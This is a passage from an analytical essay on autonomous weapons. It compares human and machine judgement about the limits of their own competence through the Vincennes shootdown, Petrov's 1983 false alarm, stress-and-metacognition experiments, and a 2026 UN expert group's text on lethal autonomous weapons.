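Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, and his report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reconstructed the shootdown from the ship's computer tapes and the crew's testimony. Iran and Iraq had been attacking ships in the Gulf for years. After an Iraqi attack on USS Stark in 1987, American commanders received rules stressing that they need not wait for someone else to shoot first. Shortly before the shootdown on 3 July 1988, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and on 2 July another American cruiser warned away an F-14.

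The next morning, Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. A console operator labelled the new radar track "unknown-assumed enemy". Unlike a closed-set classifier, the crew had a category for things they could not identify, but they treated anything in it as hostile until someone showed otherwise. The table uses the ship's recorded data, with distances in nautical miles.

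| Time (GMT) | Distance | Recorded altitude | Aboard Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | – | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:49 | 40 miles | 4,000 feet | The crew sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
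| 06:52 | 20 miles | 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 15 miles | 11,000 feet | Reports of a descent begin to reach the captain |
| 06:54 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet | Two missiles leave the ship |

Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and for much of that time he was concentrating on the gunboats. When one of the ship's guns jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim another, which sent books and loose equipment falling in the combat information centre, where the crew tracked targets.

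### A signal from the wrong aircraft

The crew of Vincennes labelled the aircraft an F-14 because of a coded radio reply. They had intelligence that Iranian F-14s answered radar queries in Mode II, a military identification signal, with the code 1100. Airliners answer in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use.

An operator selected the airliner on his console as it took off, and his equipment began receiving replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. That area did not move with the aircraft, and he left it in place for almost 90 seconds. A Mode II reply with the code 1100 then appeared. Fogarty thought it could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far. The operator attributed it to the airliner and announced a possible F-14.

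The crew did make some checks. The tactical information coordinator, who reported on tracks to the rest of the team, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. This did not rule out a military aircraft, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III. Someone also checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight, which Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, blames on the darkness of the room, a difference in time zones and the late take-off.

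The crew also gave weight to the pilot's silence, and Rogers listed it among his reasons for firing. But the pilot was probably busy talking to air traffic controllers and not listening to the distress frequencies that carried the warnings. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, only one warning, sent by another ship 40 seconds before the launch, was unmistakably meant for him. An airliner was therefore quite likely to stay silent, so silence was weak evidence of an attack.

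### Scenario fulfilment

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. Rogers received correct distances and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, when the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was losing height. He repeated this whenever he got a chance to speak on the ship's internal circuit, and by the end he was shouting. His own display would have shown the aircraft climbing steadily. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without looking at the display in front of him, and later testified that he "had no reason to doubt them."

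Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain the gap between the testimony and the tapes. They suggested scenario fulfilment, in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft might well dive. Scenario fulfilment goes further than giving too much weight to evidence that supports one's view, because the aircraft never dived.

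Other explanations are possible. Fogarty thought that the coordinator might have called out only distances, which his listeners took for altitudes. Someone who heard "eleven, ten, nine" could easily mistake a shrinking distance in miles for a falling altitude in thousands of feet. In Cox's account, Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, but the computer changed this to 4131 and gave the old number to a distant US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending, which was true of the jet. However, Fogarty concluded that the track numbers had not been mixed up, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the old number reappeared.

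Several of the crew recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at or before the launch, but the tapes show that the airliner passed through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missiles hit, as it fell. "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind," one operator said of the figure. The crew's mistaken account also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first described the aircraft as diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

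Scenario fulfilment is therefore a plausible diagnosis of the coordinator, made after the event, but not an established cause of the shootdown. Senior officers disagreed about how much his reports mattered. Crowe thought they were unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, since they began only 20 to 30 seconds before it. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Before any report of a descent reached him, Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles, but he then waited because the aircraft was emitting none of the radar signals he would have expected from a fighter.

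### The view from USS Sides

USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, shared tactical data with Vincennes through a digital link. Her captain, David Carlson, heard that the aircraft was an F-14 but judged it no threat because it was climbing and slow, he detected no radar emissions from it, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. (Carlson's own account and Fogarty's report record only this judgement, though Cox writes that Carlson took the aircraft for an airliner.) Some of his crew had worked out from the Mode III code that it was a civilian flight. They said they told the officer in charge of tactics, who did not recall hearing it.

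When Carlson heard that Rogers intended to fire, he went over his reasons again. Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced radar and weapons-control system, as well as an intelligence team. "He must know something I don't know," Carlson thought. Carlson was still checking his own reasoning for a mistake when Rogers fired.

Carlson did what the normative premise requires of someone who is about to kill. He considered whether the situation exceeded his own understanding, but his doubt led him to defer to a ship whose crew was wrong. He later said there had been enough information to prevent the attack if people had processed it properly, but neither his own assessment nor his crew's identification of a civilian flight reached Rogers.

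The comparison is not quite fair to Rogers. The aircraft was heading towards Vincennes but would pass Sides at a distance, and Sides was not fighting gunboats. Carlson's account of his thoughts also dates from 1992, when he knew the truth and had become a public critic. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports an earlier letter in which he said that Vincennes was nicknamed "Robo Cruiser". His judgement that the aircraft was no threat is better supported, because Fogarty recorded it within weeks.

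### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983 Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, an early-warning station outside Moscow, when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched missiles. He too was working when people expected an attack. GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) notes that Kremlin hardliners were increasingly convinced that one was imminent.

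According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world* (2018), a check found the satellite working properly, so following procedure would have led Petrov to report an attack. He told his commanders it was a false alarm before he knew whether it was. One of his reasons was the small number of missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he later said. He also knew the system had flaws, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

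Petrov was far from certain. Peace Magazine describes 15 seconds of shock and then a judgement, reached in less than five minutes, that was largely a guess. He spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". He also had good reasons to believe the warning. All That's Interesting's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who ‘Saved The World’* quotes him as saying the satellites had reported the launches with "the highest degree of certainty". Passing the warning on would also have been safer for him. In a press account held by the National Security Archive, he says that nobody would have criticised him for it.

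Investigators later found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches. RFE/RL adds that a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. The designers had therefore foreseen this source of error, unlike the moonrise at Thule.

The number of missiles was strong evidence, given certain assumptions. Suppose that one real attack in 100 would begin with so few, while nine false alarms in ten would show so few. These figures are invented, but with them the sight of only five missiles multiplies the odds of a false alarm by

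0.9 / 0.01 = 90.

If Petrov had initially thought an attack and a false alarm equally likely, the chance of a real attack would fall to 1 in 91, or about 1 per cent. If he had shared the hardliners' fears and thought an attack 20 times as likely as a false alarm, the chance would still be 20 in 110, or about 18 per cent. His argument required him to have a view of how nuclear wars start and to resist, to some extent, the mood around him.

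How much depended on Petrov is less clear. Peace Magazine reports that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff's headquarters, so others could have questioned it or acted on it. Much of the story comes from interviews he gave years later.

### The same kind of reasoning

Petrov reasoned in a similar way to the Vincennes crew, although people often present him as their opposite. He let an expectation about how an enemy would behave outweigh what his instruments showed. If the five missiles had been real, his reasoning might now be cited as an example of scenario fulfilment. People's knowledge of the circumstances can lead them to correct a machine's error, as Petrov did, or to override accurate data, as the Vincennes crew did.

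Petrov doubted the warning system but knew that he might be wrong. The coordinator aboard Vincennes was certain he was tracking an F-14, although he and the air-defence adviser had an altitude display that could have made them question this. Petrov had no simple check that would have told him whether the warning was real.

A fully automatic ship might also have shot down the airliner that Vincennes destroyed. A defender of automation could cite Fogarty's conclusion that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computer. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported at the time that the inquiry blamed the operators and not Aegis. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so it had not judged this one to be an airliner. Its equipment also contributed to the mistake, because the listening area did not follow the target and the large screens did not show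 altitude. A fully automatic ship would have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes Crowe as saying that even without the false signal, the airliner would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile". A program that fired at any silent, approaching aircraft with that label would have shot down the airliner too.

### Unused and absent capacities

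The crew of Vincennes knew what an airliner was. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the contact was "possible COMAIR", the Navy's abbreviation for commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. A closed-set classifier whose only labels are "tank", "truck" and "artillery gun" cannot consider that an object might be a harvester. People therefore fail differently from such a classifier, which lacks a capacity that the crew had but failed to use.

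One reason to think this matters morally is that we can reasonably demand that people use the abilities they have. The air-defence adviser would have understood an order to check the altitude before firing, and he could have obeyed it with a glance. The passengers also had some chance of being saved because someone in the room had the right idea, whereas a farmer whose harvester is on no list has no such chance, even on a quiet day.

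Being able to do better is also the usual ground for blame, but nobody was held to blame in this case. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for failing to make sure that his information was accurate, but Crowe objected and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Fogarty recommended no action against anyone and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* criticised the attempt to shift responsibility to Iran on the ground that it had let the airliner fly.

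It is also unclear whether the coordinator still had the capacity in the last minute. If fatigue and stress had made him unable to read his display correctly, then for that minute he was closer to the classifier than to a rested sailor. Responsibility would then shift to whoever put him in that position, much as we blame the drunk hunter for drinking before he went out. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, Rogers created much of the time pressure himself by racing towards the gunboats for half an hour. But responsibility for what a classifier does can also be traced back to the people who fielded it. They can know beforehand, though, that it will never recognise a harvester, while a captain cannot know that his crew will fail to recognise an airliner, and he can train them to do better.

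The obvious reply is that the victims are just as dead whether a crew or a machine misjudged their aircraft. Suppose crews misjudge 10 of every 1,000 ambiguous aircraft, spread evenly over all types, while a machine misjudges only one, of a type missing from its list. Passengers who did not know which type they would be flying in would choose the machine, and the crews' capacity to do better would not comfort them much. A critic can answer that the machine puts the whole risk on people who fly in that one type, who never agreed to this. That is a serious objection about fairness, but it may not justify nine more mistaken attacks.

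These human failures do not refute the normative premise, however. An unused capacity to judge risk is enough if the premise requires only a general ability. But if each killing must result from a competent judgement of the risk on that occasion, the attack on Flight 655 did not meet the condition, even if Rogers was blameless. The case then shows that people sometimes kill when they should not. That does not make it permissible for a machine to do the same, though it does count against applying the premise only to machines.

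### Two cases without a denominator

Neither case shows how often people make such mistakes. We remember Vincennes because so many people died, and Petrov because he was right. We may never hear about an officer who believed a false alarm if his superior did not, and a crew that nearly fired on an airliner has little reason to publicise it.

*Shoot Dont Shoot* (Air Power Development Centre, 2021), an Australian air force study, is dedicated to the people killed on Flight 655 and in two later American attacks. In 1994, American fighters shot down two US helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, and in 2015 an American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42. Adding these cases does not give an error rate either, because a list of disasters omits the occasions on which people judged correctly.

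Fogarty's report contains some of the figures needed to calculate a rate. Between 2 June and 2 July 1988, US forces in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew that learned from these encounters would expect a challenged aircraft to be military. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one of the region's control centres in one week. The crews had presumably recognised most airliners without challenging them, so the low number of challenges to airliners could reflect good judgement or just the fact that most airliners flew high and far from the ships.

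A warship's challenge could be dangerous even when the aircraft obeyed. On 8 June a British Airways flight turned when USS Halyburton ordered it to, and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. Nobody fired, so a count of shootdowns would leave this incident out. To measure how often people recognise the limits of their competence under stress, researchers have to record correct judgements as well as mistakes, which is easier in an experiment than in a war.

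## Experiments on human self-knowledge under stress

In an experiment, unlike aboard a warship, researchers know the right answer to every question and can ask people how sure they are of each answer. They can therefore measure how well people do a task separately from how well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The second ability is a form of metacognition, a person's assessment of their own knowledge and performance.

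### Measuring self-knowledge

*Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review, distinguishes calibration, the match between overall confidence and performance, from metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Like the machine that forecast 0.60 for every task, a person can judge her average performance accurately without knowing which of her answers to trust.

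Metacognitive sensitivity depends partly on skill at the task. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, consider someone who guesses throughout a test with two possible answers. Half the answers are right by chance, so introspection can't pick them out. If stress makes people worse at judging their own answers, it may be because stress made the task harder. Psychologists correct for this with an efficiency ratio, which divides metacognitive sensitivity (meta-d′) by task sensitivity (d′).

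The lower figure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of thing, and is 0 for someone who guesses. Suppose a soldier calls 84 per cent of tanks "tank", but also 16 per cent of trucks. About 84 per cent of the standard bell curve lies below 1 and about 16 per cent lies below −1, so the soldier's d′ is the difference between 1 and −1, which is 2.

Meta-d′, measured in the same units as d′, is the d′ that a perfect judge of her own answers would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. A ratio of meta-d′ to d′ of 1 is ideal, as *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* explains, and a lower one indicates a failure of self-awareness. The table gives invented results for three soldiers who each sort 1,000 vehicles, half of them tanks, and say whether they are sure of each answer.

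| | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Right answers | 841 | 841 | 691 |
| Right and sure | 500 | 500 | 411 |
| Wrong answers | 159 | 159 | 309 |
| Wrong but sure | 23 | 57 | 110 |
| Meta-d′ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Efficiency ratio | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Ben and Ana recognise vehicles equally well, but Ben is sure of 36 per cent of his wrong answers and Ana of only 14 per cent of hers. If they act only on answers they are sure of, whether "tank" or "truck", Ben makes 57 mistakes and Ana makes 23. Carl is also sure of 36 per cent of his wrong answers, but his ratio is 1 because nobody with his limited skill could do better.

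### Cortisol and confidence

Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, asked 120 students in Chile to give a talk and do mental arithmetic in front of three unsupportive judges. They measured the stress hormone cortisol in the students' saliva and later picked 27 students, nine each with high, medium and low levels. A year after the talk, these 27 took a visual test of 320 trials. In each trial they saw two brief displays of striped patches, chose the display with a higher-contrast patch, and marked their confidence on a scale.

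The three groups each got about 83 per cent of answers right, and their average confidence was 84 per cent. But the students who had reacted most strongly to stress were worse at telling which of their answers were right. Reyes and colleagues measured this with a version of AUROC, here the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. It was 0.78 for the low-cortisol group, 0.73 for the medium and 0.68 for the high. Since accuracy was the same, poorer eyesight or attention to the patches does not explain the difference.

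This is suggestive evidence from a small study. Only the difference between the high and low groups was statistically reliable. The researchers did not randomly assign students to be stressed, and the only deliberate stressor during the visual test came halfway through, when an experimenter entered and said there was a problem with the student's responses. The three groups reported similar levels of anxiety. The high reactors' heart rates varied more, which Reyes and colleagues interpret as a sign of stress, but some lasting difference between the groups could still explain the result.

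Reyes, Vivanco-Carlevari and colleagues (2020) later tested the hormone directly. In *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, they gave 22 men 20 milligrams of hydrocortisone, a synthetic form of cortisol, and 24 men a placebo. The men did not know which they had taken. In the first three of five blocks of a similar visual test, the hydrocortisone group had a lower efficiency ratio than the placebo group.

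The difference disappeared in the last two blocks, although cortisol was still raised, and Reyes and colleagues can only speculate about why. The hydrocortisone group also did better at the visual task in the second block. This could have exaggerated the effect, because a higher d′ lowers the ratio unless meta-d′ rises with it, but the analysis adjusted for this difference in performance.

The men on hydrocortisone did not report feeling more stressed than the others, and their average confidence was no different. They apparently could not tell that their self-judgement had got worse. Telling soldiers to hold fire when they feel too stressed to judge would not help someone in this state. He would need another person, or a fixed rule about hours on duty, to stop him. Other stress hormones may matter too. Reyes and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Hauser and colleagues in which propranolol,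 a drug that blocks noradrenaline, improved metacognition.

In *Hot metacognition*, Smith, Bisby and colleagues (2024) found no such effect for their group as a whole. Their 27 volunteers took a picture-memory test at home. Later, in a clinic, they spent 12 minutes alternating between holding a hand in ice water and doing arithmetic for an assessor who criticised them, then took the memory test again with new pictures. The average efficiency ratio did not clearly change, but the data were compatible with a moderate fall or a moderate rise. Everyone took the test after stress second, so practice may have hidden a decline.

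Volunteers who found the procedure more stressful, painful and unpleasant did have lower ratios afterwards. When Smith and colleagues analysed these three ratings separately, only unpleasantness was clearly related to the ratio. They also compared 36 people who had intrusive memories after a traumatic or stressful event with 44 people who had no mental health problems, and found no difference in the ratio. In *Interoception of breathing and its relationship with anxiety*, people with moderate anxiety were less confident than calmer people when judging whether something was obstructing their breathing, but both groups had a ratio of about 0.8.

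Threat can even improve performance. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, the prospect of an electric shock raised participants' average sensitivity (d′) from 1.55 to 1.66. Together, these experiments make it likely that a surge of cortisol can temporarily impair self-knowledge on a simple visual task. They give little idea of how large the effect would be in someone under fire.

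### Soldiers who were sure of the wrong face

Military survival training produces far more stress than a laboratory can. In *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons*, Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004) studied trainees who went through mock interrogations, some much more stressful than others. The trainees later tried to identify their interrogators. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource* (2025), nearly seven in ten of those in the high-stress condition picked the wrong person. Those among them who were certain were no more likely to be right than those who had doubts.

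This result is much worse than the one in Chile, where even the high-cortisol students' confidence was informative. But it may not show that stress damaged the trainees' self-knowledge. If they hardly remembered the face, Fleming and Lau's point about guessing applies, and their confidence could not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They also made their choices after the interrogation, so stress may have damaged their memory rather than their ability to judge it. An officer who relies on a scout's report faces the same danger either way, because the scout may be as certain when he is wrong as when he is right.

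A commander might learn more about her soldiers' abilities by testing them than by asking them. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2007) gave 53 Army personnel a standard test of memory for faces two days after a stressful interrogation. Those who did well on the test also tended to be better at identifying their interrogator. If such a test also works when given before a stressful event, a commander could use it to learn the limits of her soldiers' abilities, much as she could learn a weapon's limits from a trial.

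### Police officers who expected to be shot

*Shoot or don't shoot?* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012) examined police officers' decisions about whether to fire. Thirty-six officers watched life-size videos of suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered with empty hands. To make the officers anxious, the researchers switched on a cannon that shot small plastic bullets at them.

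*The Anxiety Bias*, a newsletter's summary of the experiment, reports that each officer faced 48 suspects with the cannon on and 48 with it off. The officers shot about 12 per cent of surrendering suspects when it was off and about 18 per cent when it was on. Eye-tracking of 20 officers found little change in where they looked. Their mistaken shots came about a tenth of a second sooner than their correct ones, which suggests that they fired before they could see whether the suspect had a gun.

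Nieuwenhuys and colleagues conclude that anxious officers acted more on their expectation of a threat and less on what was in front of them. This resembles the scenario fulfilment that Fogarty's advisers suspected aboard USS Vincennes, though here the researchers could compare the officers' behavior with how they acted when calmer. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012), anxious officers also shot an approaching suspect earlier, although anxiety did not seem to affect their perception of distance.

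Some of the change may have been a response to the stakes. With the cannon on, an armed suspect could hurt the officer, and Chow's rule lowers the threshold for acting when holding back becomes more harmful. A lower threshold puts people who surrender at greater risk of being shot by mistake. Akinola and Mendes (2012), in *Stress-induced cortisol facilitates threat-related decision making among police officers*, report a benefit from cortisol, the hormone that impaired self-knowledge in the Chilean study, so stress does not make every part of a shooting decision worse. A plastic bullet in the leg is a mild threat compared with a real gunfight, and the officers were calmer by temperament than most people.

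The experiment measured whether officers shot the wrong people, but not whether they knew when they were likely to. Many showed some self-knowledge afterwards, when it was too late to be useful, by saying that the first sight of a suspect had often been enough to make them shoot.

Training can reduce some effects of anxiety. In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had 27 officers shoot at an opponent who sometimes fired back with coloured soap cartridges. At first, they were all less accurate when anxious. The group that then practised against an opponent who fired back no longer lost accuracy when anxious. This training improved the officers' aim, which is a first-order competence. To train second-order competence, instructors would also have to ask officers before each shot how sure they were of hitting, and show them afterwards how often they had been right.

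### Confidence before and after a decision

According to *Low Cognitive Load and Reduced Arousal Impede Practice Effects on Executive Functioning*, people who feel confident tend to act decisively, while people who lack confidence tend to turn to other goals. Good self-knowledge should therefore prevent some bad decisions. But in the stress experiments with confidence ratings, participants gave each rating after they had answered. *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* notes that the metacognitive efficiency ratio can exceed 1 when people have to answer in a hurry, presumably because they keep thinking after they answer and realise their mistake. A soldier who realised his mistake immediately after firing could therefore get an excellent score on such a test.

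The students in Chile took 0.7 or 0.8 seconds to answer and more than another second to mark their confidence, though they spent part of that extra time moving a marker along a scale. Anxious police officers fired at armed suspects in less than half a second, and an officer who fires that quickly is unlikely to have stopped to assess his own reliability. Any sensitivity to risk would have to be part of the skill itself, as Henderson and Horgan think it is in a good hunter.

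A more serious limitation is that none of these tests put participants in a situation outside their competence. The students always knew that one of two displays contained the patch, and the officers knew that each suspect would either shoot or surrender. The tests therefore covered only error and doubt about familiar questions. Unrecognised ignorance would arise if, for example, an officer who had learned only about guns and empty hands faced a suspect raising a mobile phone to film.

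Research on ordinary confidence suggests one reason people might do better than a classifier in such a case. Rahnev's *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* reviews experiments in which one condition makes people more confident but no more accurate. One proposed cause is positive evidence bias, a tendency to base confidence on the evidence for the chosen answer and neglect the evidence against it. This bias is a fault when the choice is between a tank and a truck, but it might help with the harvester in the worked example. A person who attended mainly to how tank-like an object was would feel less sure about the harvester than about the real tank, a difference that softmax discarded. Nobody in these experiments saw a new kind of object, so this is only a conjecture.

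*Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection* describes tests with symbols like those that air-traffic controllers and military commanders use. With only four symbols on the screen and about seven seconds to study them, people detected changes with 65 per cent accuracy. The participants were not experts, and trained operators might do better because they can read the symbols as a meaningful scene. Researchers could use the same method to test how well soldiers know what they have missed.

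### How much self-knowledge is enough?

These experiments support the reply that people under stress misjudge themselves too, so the normative premise cannot require perfect self-knowledge. But the fall from 0.78 to 0.68 among students looking at striped patches does not make a classifier any more likely to notice a harvester. Arguing from human failings lowers the standard a machine has to meet, but a defender must still show that the machine meets it.

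A minimum efficiency ratio would give perverse results as a standard for permission to fire. If soldiers needed a ratio of at least 0.8, Carl would qualify and Ben would not, even though Carl is wrong more often when he is sure. Of the 521 answers Carl is sure of, 110 (21 per cent) are wrong, compared with 57 of Ben's 557 (10 per cent). The ratio is useful to researchers because it separates self-knowledge from skill, but the safety of the people at risk depends on both.

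A classifier could score 1 on tanks and trucks and still label every harvester "tank" with high confidence. The standard should therefore be based on the wrongful attacks that remain after the decision-maker has had the chance to hold fire, including those in unfamiliar situations.

It is also unclear which human should set the standard. Critics will want to compare the machine with a rested, well-trained soldier, and defenders with the exhausted soldier who would be there in its place. The defenders' comparison is the relevant one if an army is choosing between sending that soldier and sending the machine. But the army often has other choices, such as relieving the soldier or giving him more time, and it should not be able to justify a poor machine by comparing it with people it has overworked.

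Even a fair comparison cannot settle whether an attack is permissible. Suppose a machine shot 15 per cent of the people who surrendered to it, compared with 18 per cent for the anxious officers. The machine would do better than the officers, but hardly anyone would think it good enough. The premise needs its own minimum level, like Haque's minimum level of certainty. Psychologists can estimate who would reach that level, but they cannot set it.

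### Putting people and machines to the same test

The stress experiments described here tested only people, not programs. In the trial outlined earlier, an outside team would choose new vehicles after soldiers and programs had finished training, so both would face the same unfamiliar cases. To measure self-knowledge as well as recognition, the trial would have to record their confidence before each choice and let them attack, hold fire or ask for help.

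Some cases should involve familiar objects in unfamiliar circumstances, such as a tank whose crew is climbing out with raised hands. Most should be ordinary, so that nobody can do well by refusing everything. The researchers would then compare how many wrongful attacks the soldiers and the program made at the same rate of needless refusals. Soldiers should take the test both rested and under stress. Dust, jamming and damaged sensors can impair a program, so it should also be tested under those conditions, with the same time limit as the soldiers.

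One practical difficulty is that novelty wears off. Once a soldier has seen one harvester, the next is no longer new to him, whereas researchers can show each new object to a fresh copy of the program. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a group that catches 50 per cent of novel cases and one that catches 70 per cent, researchers would need about 90 independent observations from each group. If each soldier saw five novel cases, that would take at least 18 soldiers per group, and probably more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Reyes and colleagues had nine students in each group in their 2015 study.

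Soldiers and programs should also take the test together, since a weapon's decision procedure may include both. If each misses 30 per cent of novel objects and their misses are unrelated, 9 per cent will get past both. If they miss the same objects, the figure stays at 30 per cent, and adding a person or a novelty flag to the procedure will not have reduced the misses.

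## A United Nations text that assigns knowledge of limits to people

A United Nations expert group adopted a text on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text relies on dividing the decision to attack between a person and a machine. The person can judge before the launch where the weapon will work properly, and the weapon can then find the targets without the person examining them.

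The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The treaty has 128 member states, and any one of them can block a decision. The group's text is a non-binding "set of elements" for a possible future agreement.

### What people are supposed to know

The division of labour is clearest in the *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had reached by that December. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's parameters. It says that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". So if the law requires anyone to know a weapon's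 limits, it must be a person.

The draft prohibits the use of a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. They should also use testing, realistic simulations and training to ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, for instance by learning during use. This restriction keeps the commander's knowledge of the weapon useful.

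The draft does not require a weapon to recognise an unfamiliar object. Even the American directive requires more of the machine, because a weapon must stop or request operator input when it cannot keep within set limits.

### What changed before adoption

Delegations argued over the wording until the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had stopped the clock. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some others weakened provisions that had wide support. The table compares the December draft with the adopted report as the chair, delegations and Human Rights Watch have described it.

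| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Prohibits use | Probably still prohibits use |
| Practical measures for human control | Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | Some measures remain, but Panama regretted gaps in the practical guidance |
| Weapons that change their own mission | A person must be involved in significant changes | France listed limits on this among the missing elements |
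| Capabilities and limitations | States ensure that people understand them | States ensure that people can understand the weapon's use and effects |
| Manufacture and transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain" | No provision |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | No reference |

The first row is marked "probably" because it rests on an inference. The prohibition was paragraph 32 of the July 2026 draft, and a few hours before adoption Türkiye still listed a paragraph 32 among the provisions containing "must". The July draft also added requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the final negotiations removed.

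The change in the fourth row is small but important. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explaining on 3 September that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so the text would instead ensure that the system "can be understood". He used the same phrase when he presented the adopted report the following week.

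In fairness to him, a state can train its officers but cannot guarantee that they understand what they were taught. But a state could satisfy the new wording by issuing a manual that its officers never read. The air-defence adviser aboard USS Vincennes could have understood that the airliner was climbing, because the display in front of him showed its altitude. If a commander does not know that her weapon labels harvesters as tanks, the farmer is no safer because she could have found out.

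### Confining a weapon to what it can recognise

The text implies a reply to the argument against autonomous weapons. The weapon does not have to recognise its own limits if a commander knows them and sends it only where its categories are sufficient. The commander's knowledge can then satisfy the condition on permissible killing, if that condition applies to the whole decision procedure rather than to the classifier alone.

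Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person operating such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The reply to this difficulty is that she only needs to know that anything the weapon attacks within its limits will be a lawful target. This is the closed-world assumption again, since the commander gives the same kind of assurance about a patch of desert that an airline gives about its timetable.

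*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), an article in the journal Ethics and Armed Forces, supports the reply by arguing that no weapon is reliable or unreliable in general. Even a rifle has no single rate of jamming. It may jam more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. A marine who regularly clears the sand out of it will also get better results than an untrained person. The article concludes that we should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a particular person uses it.

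The article's example of a limited weapon is the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view. It cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one, so it may well destroy the wrong one if it is fired into an area that contains both. The article describes this as predictable misbehaviour, because the missile does what its designers intended and whoever used it there is at fault. On this view, a weapon's limitations are acceptable if the user compensates for them.

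The Phalanx, the ship's gun that Devitt discusses, is an example of a weapon whose categories may suffice, since its task is narrow and few civilian objects far out at sea would meet its criteria. People aboard the ship know the gun's limits and can switch it off when a friendly helicopter is due, but they have to remember to do so.

Clearing an enemy trench is a harder case. The article suggests that an army could permissibly use a fully autonomous system for this if the mission were short and confined to that purely military site. Gunners may shell such a trench without making a new judgement for each shell, and the article questions why a machine should need to. The comparison holds as long as everyone in the trench is still fighting. If the soldiers raise their hands, an observer can tell the gunners to stop, but a machine that cannot recognise surrender and has no link to its operators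 will keep attacking. Confining the weapon to the trench does not solve this, because the surrendering soldiers are inside it.

### When the place changes after launch

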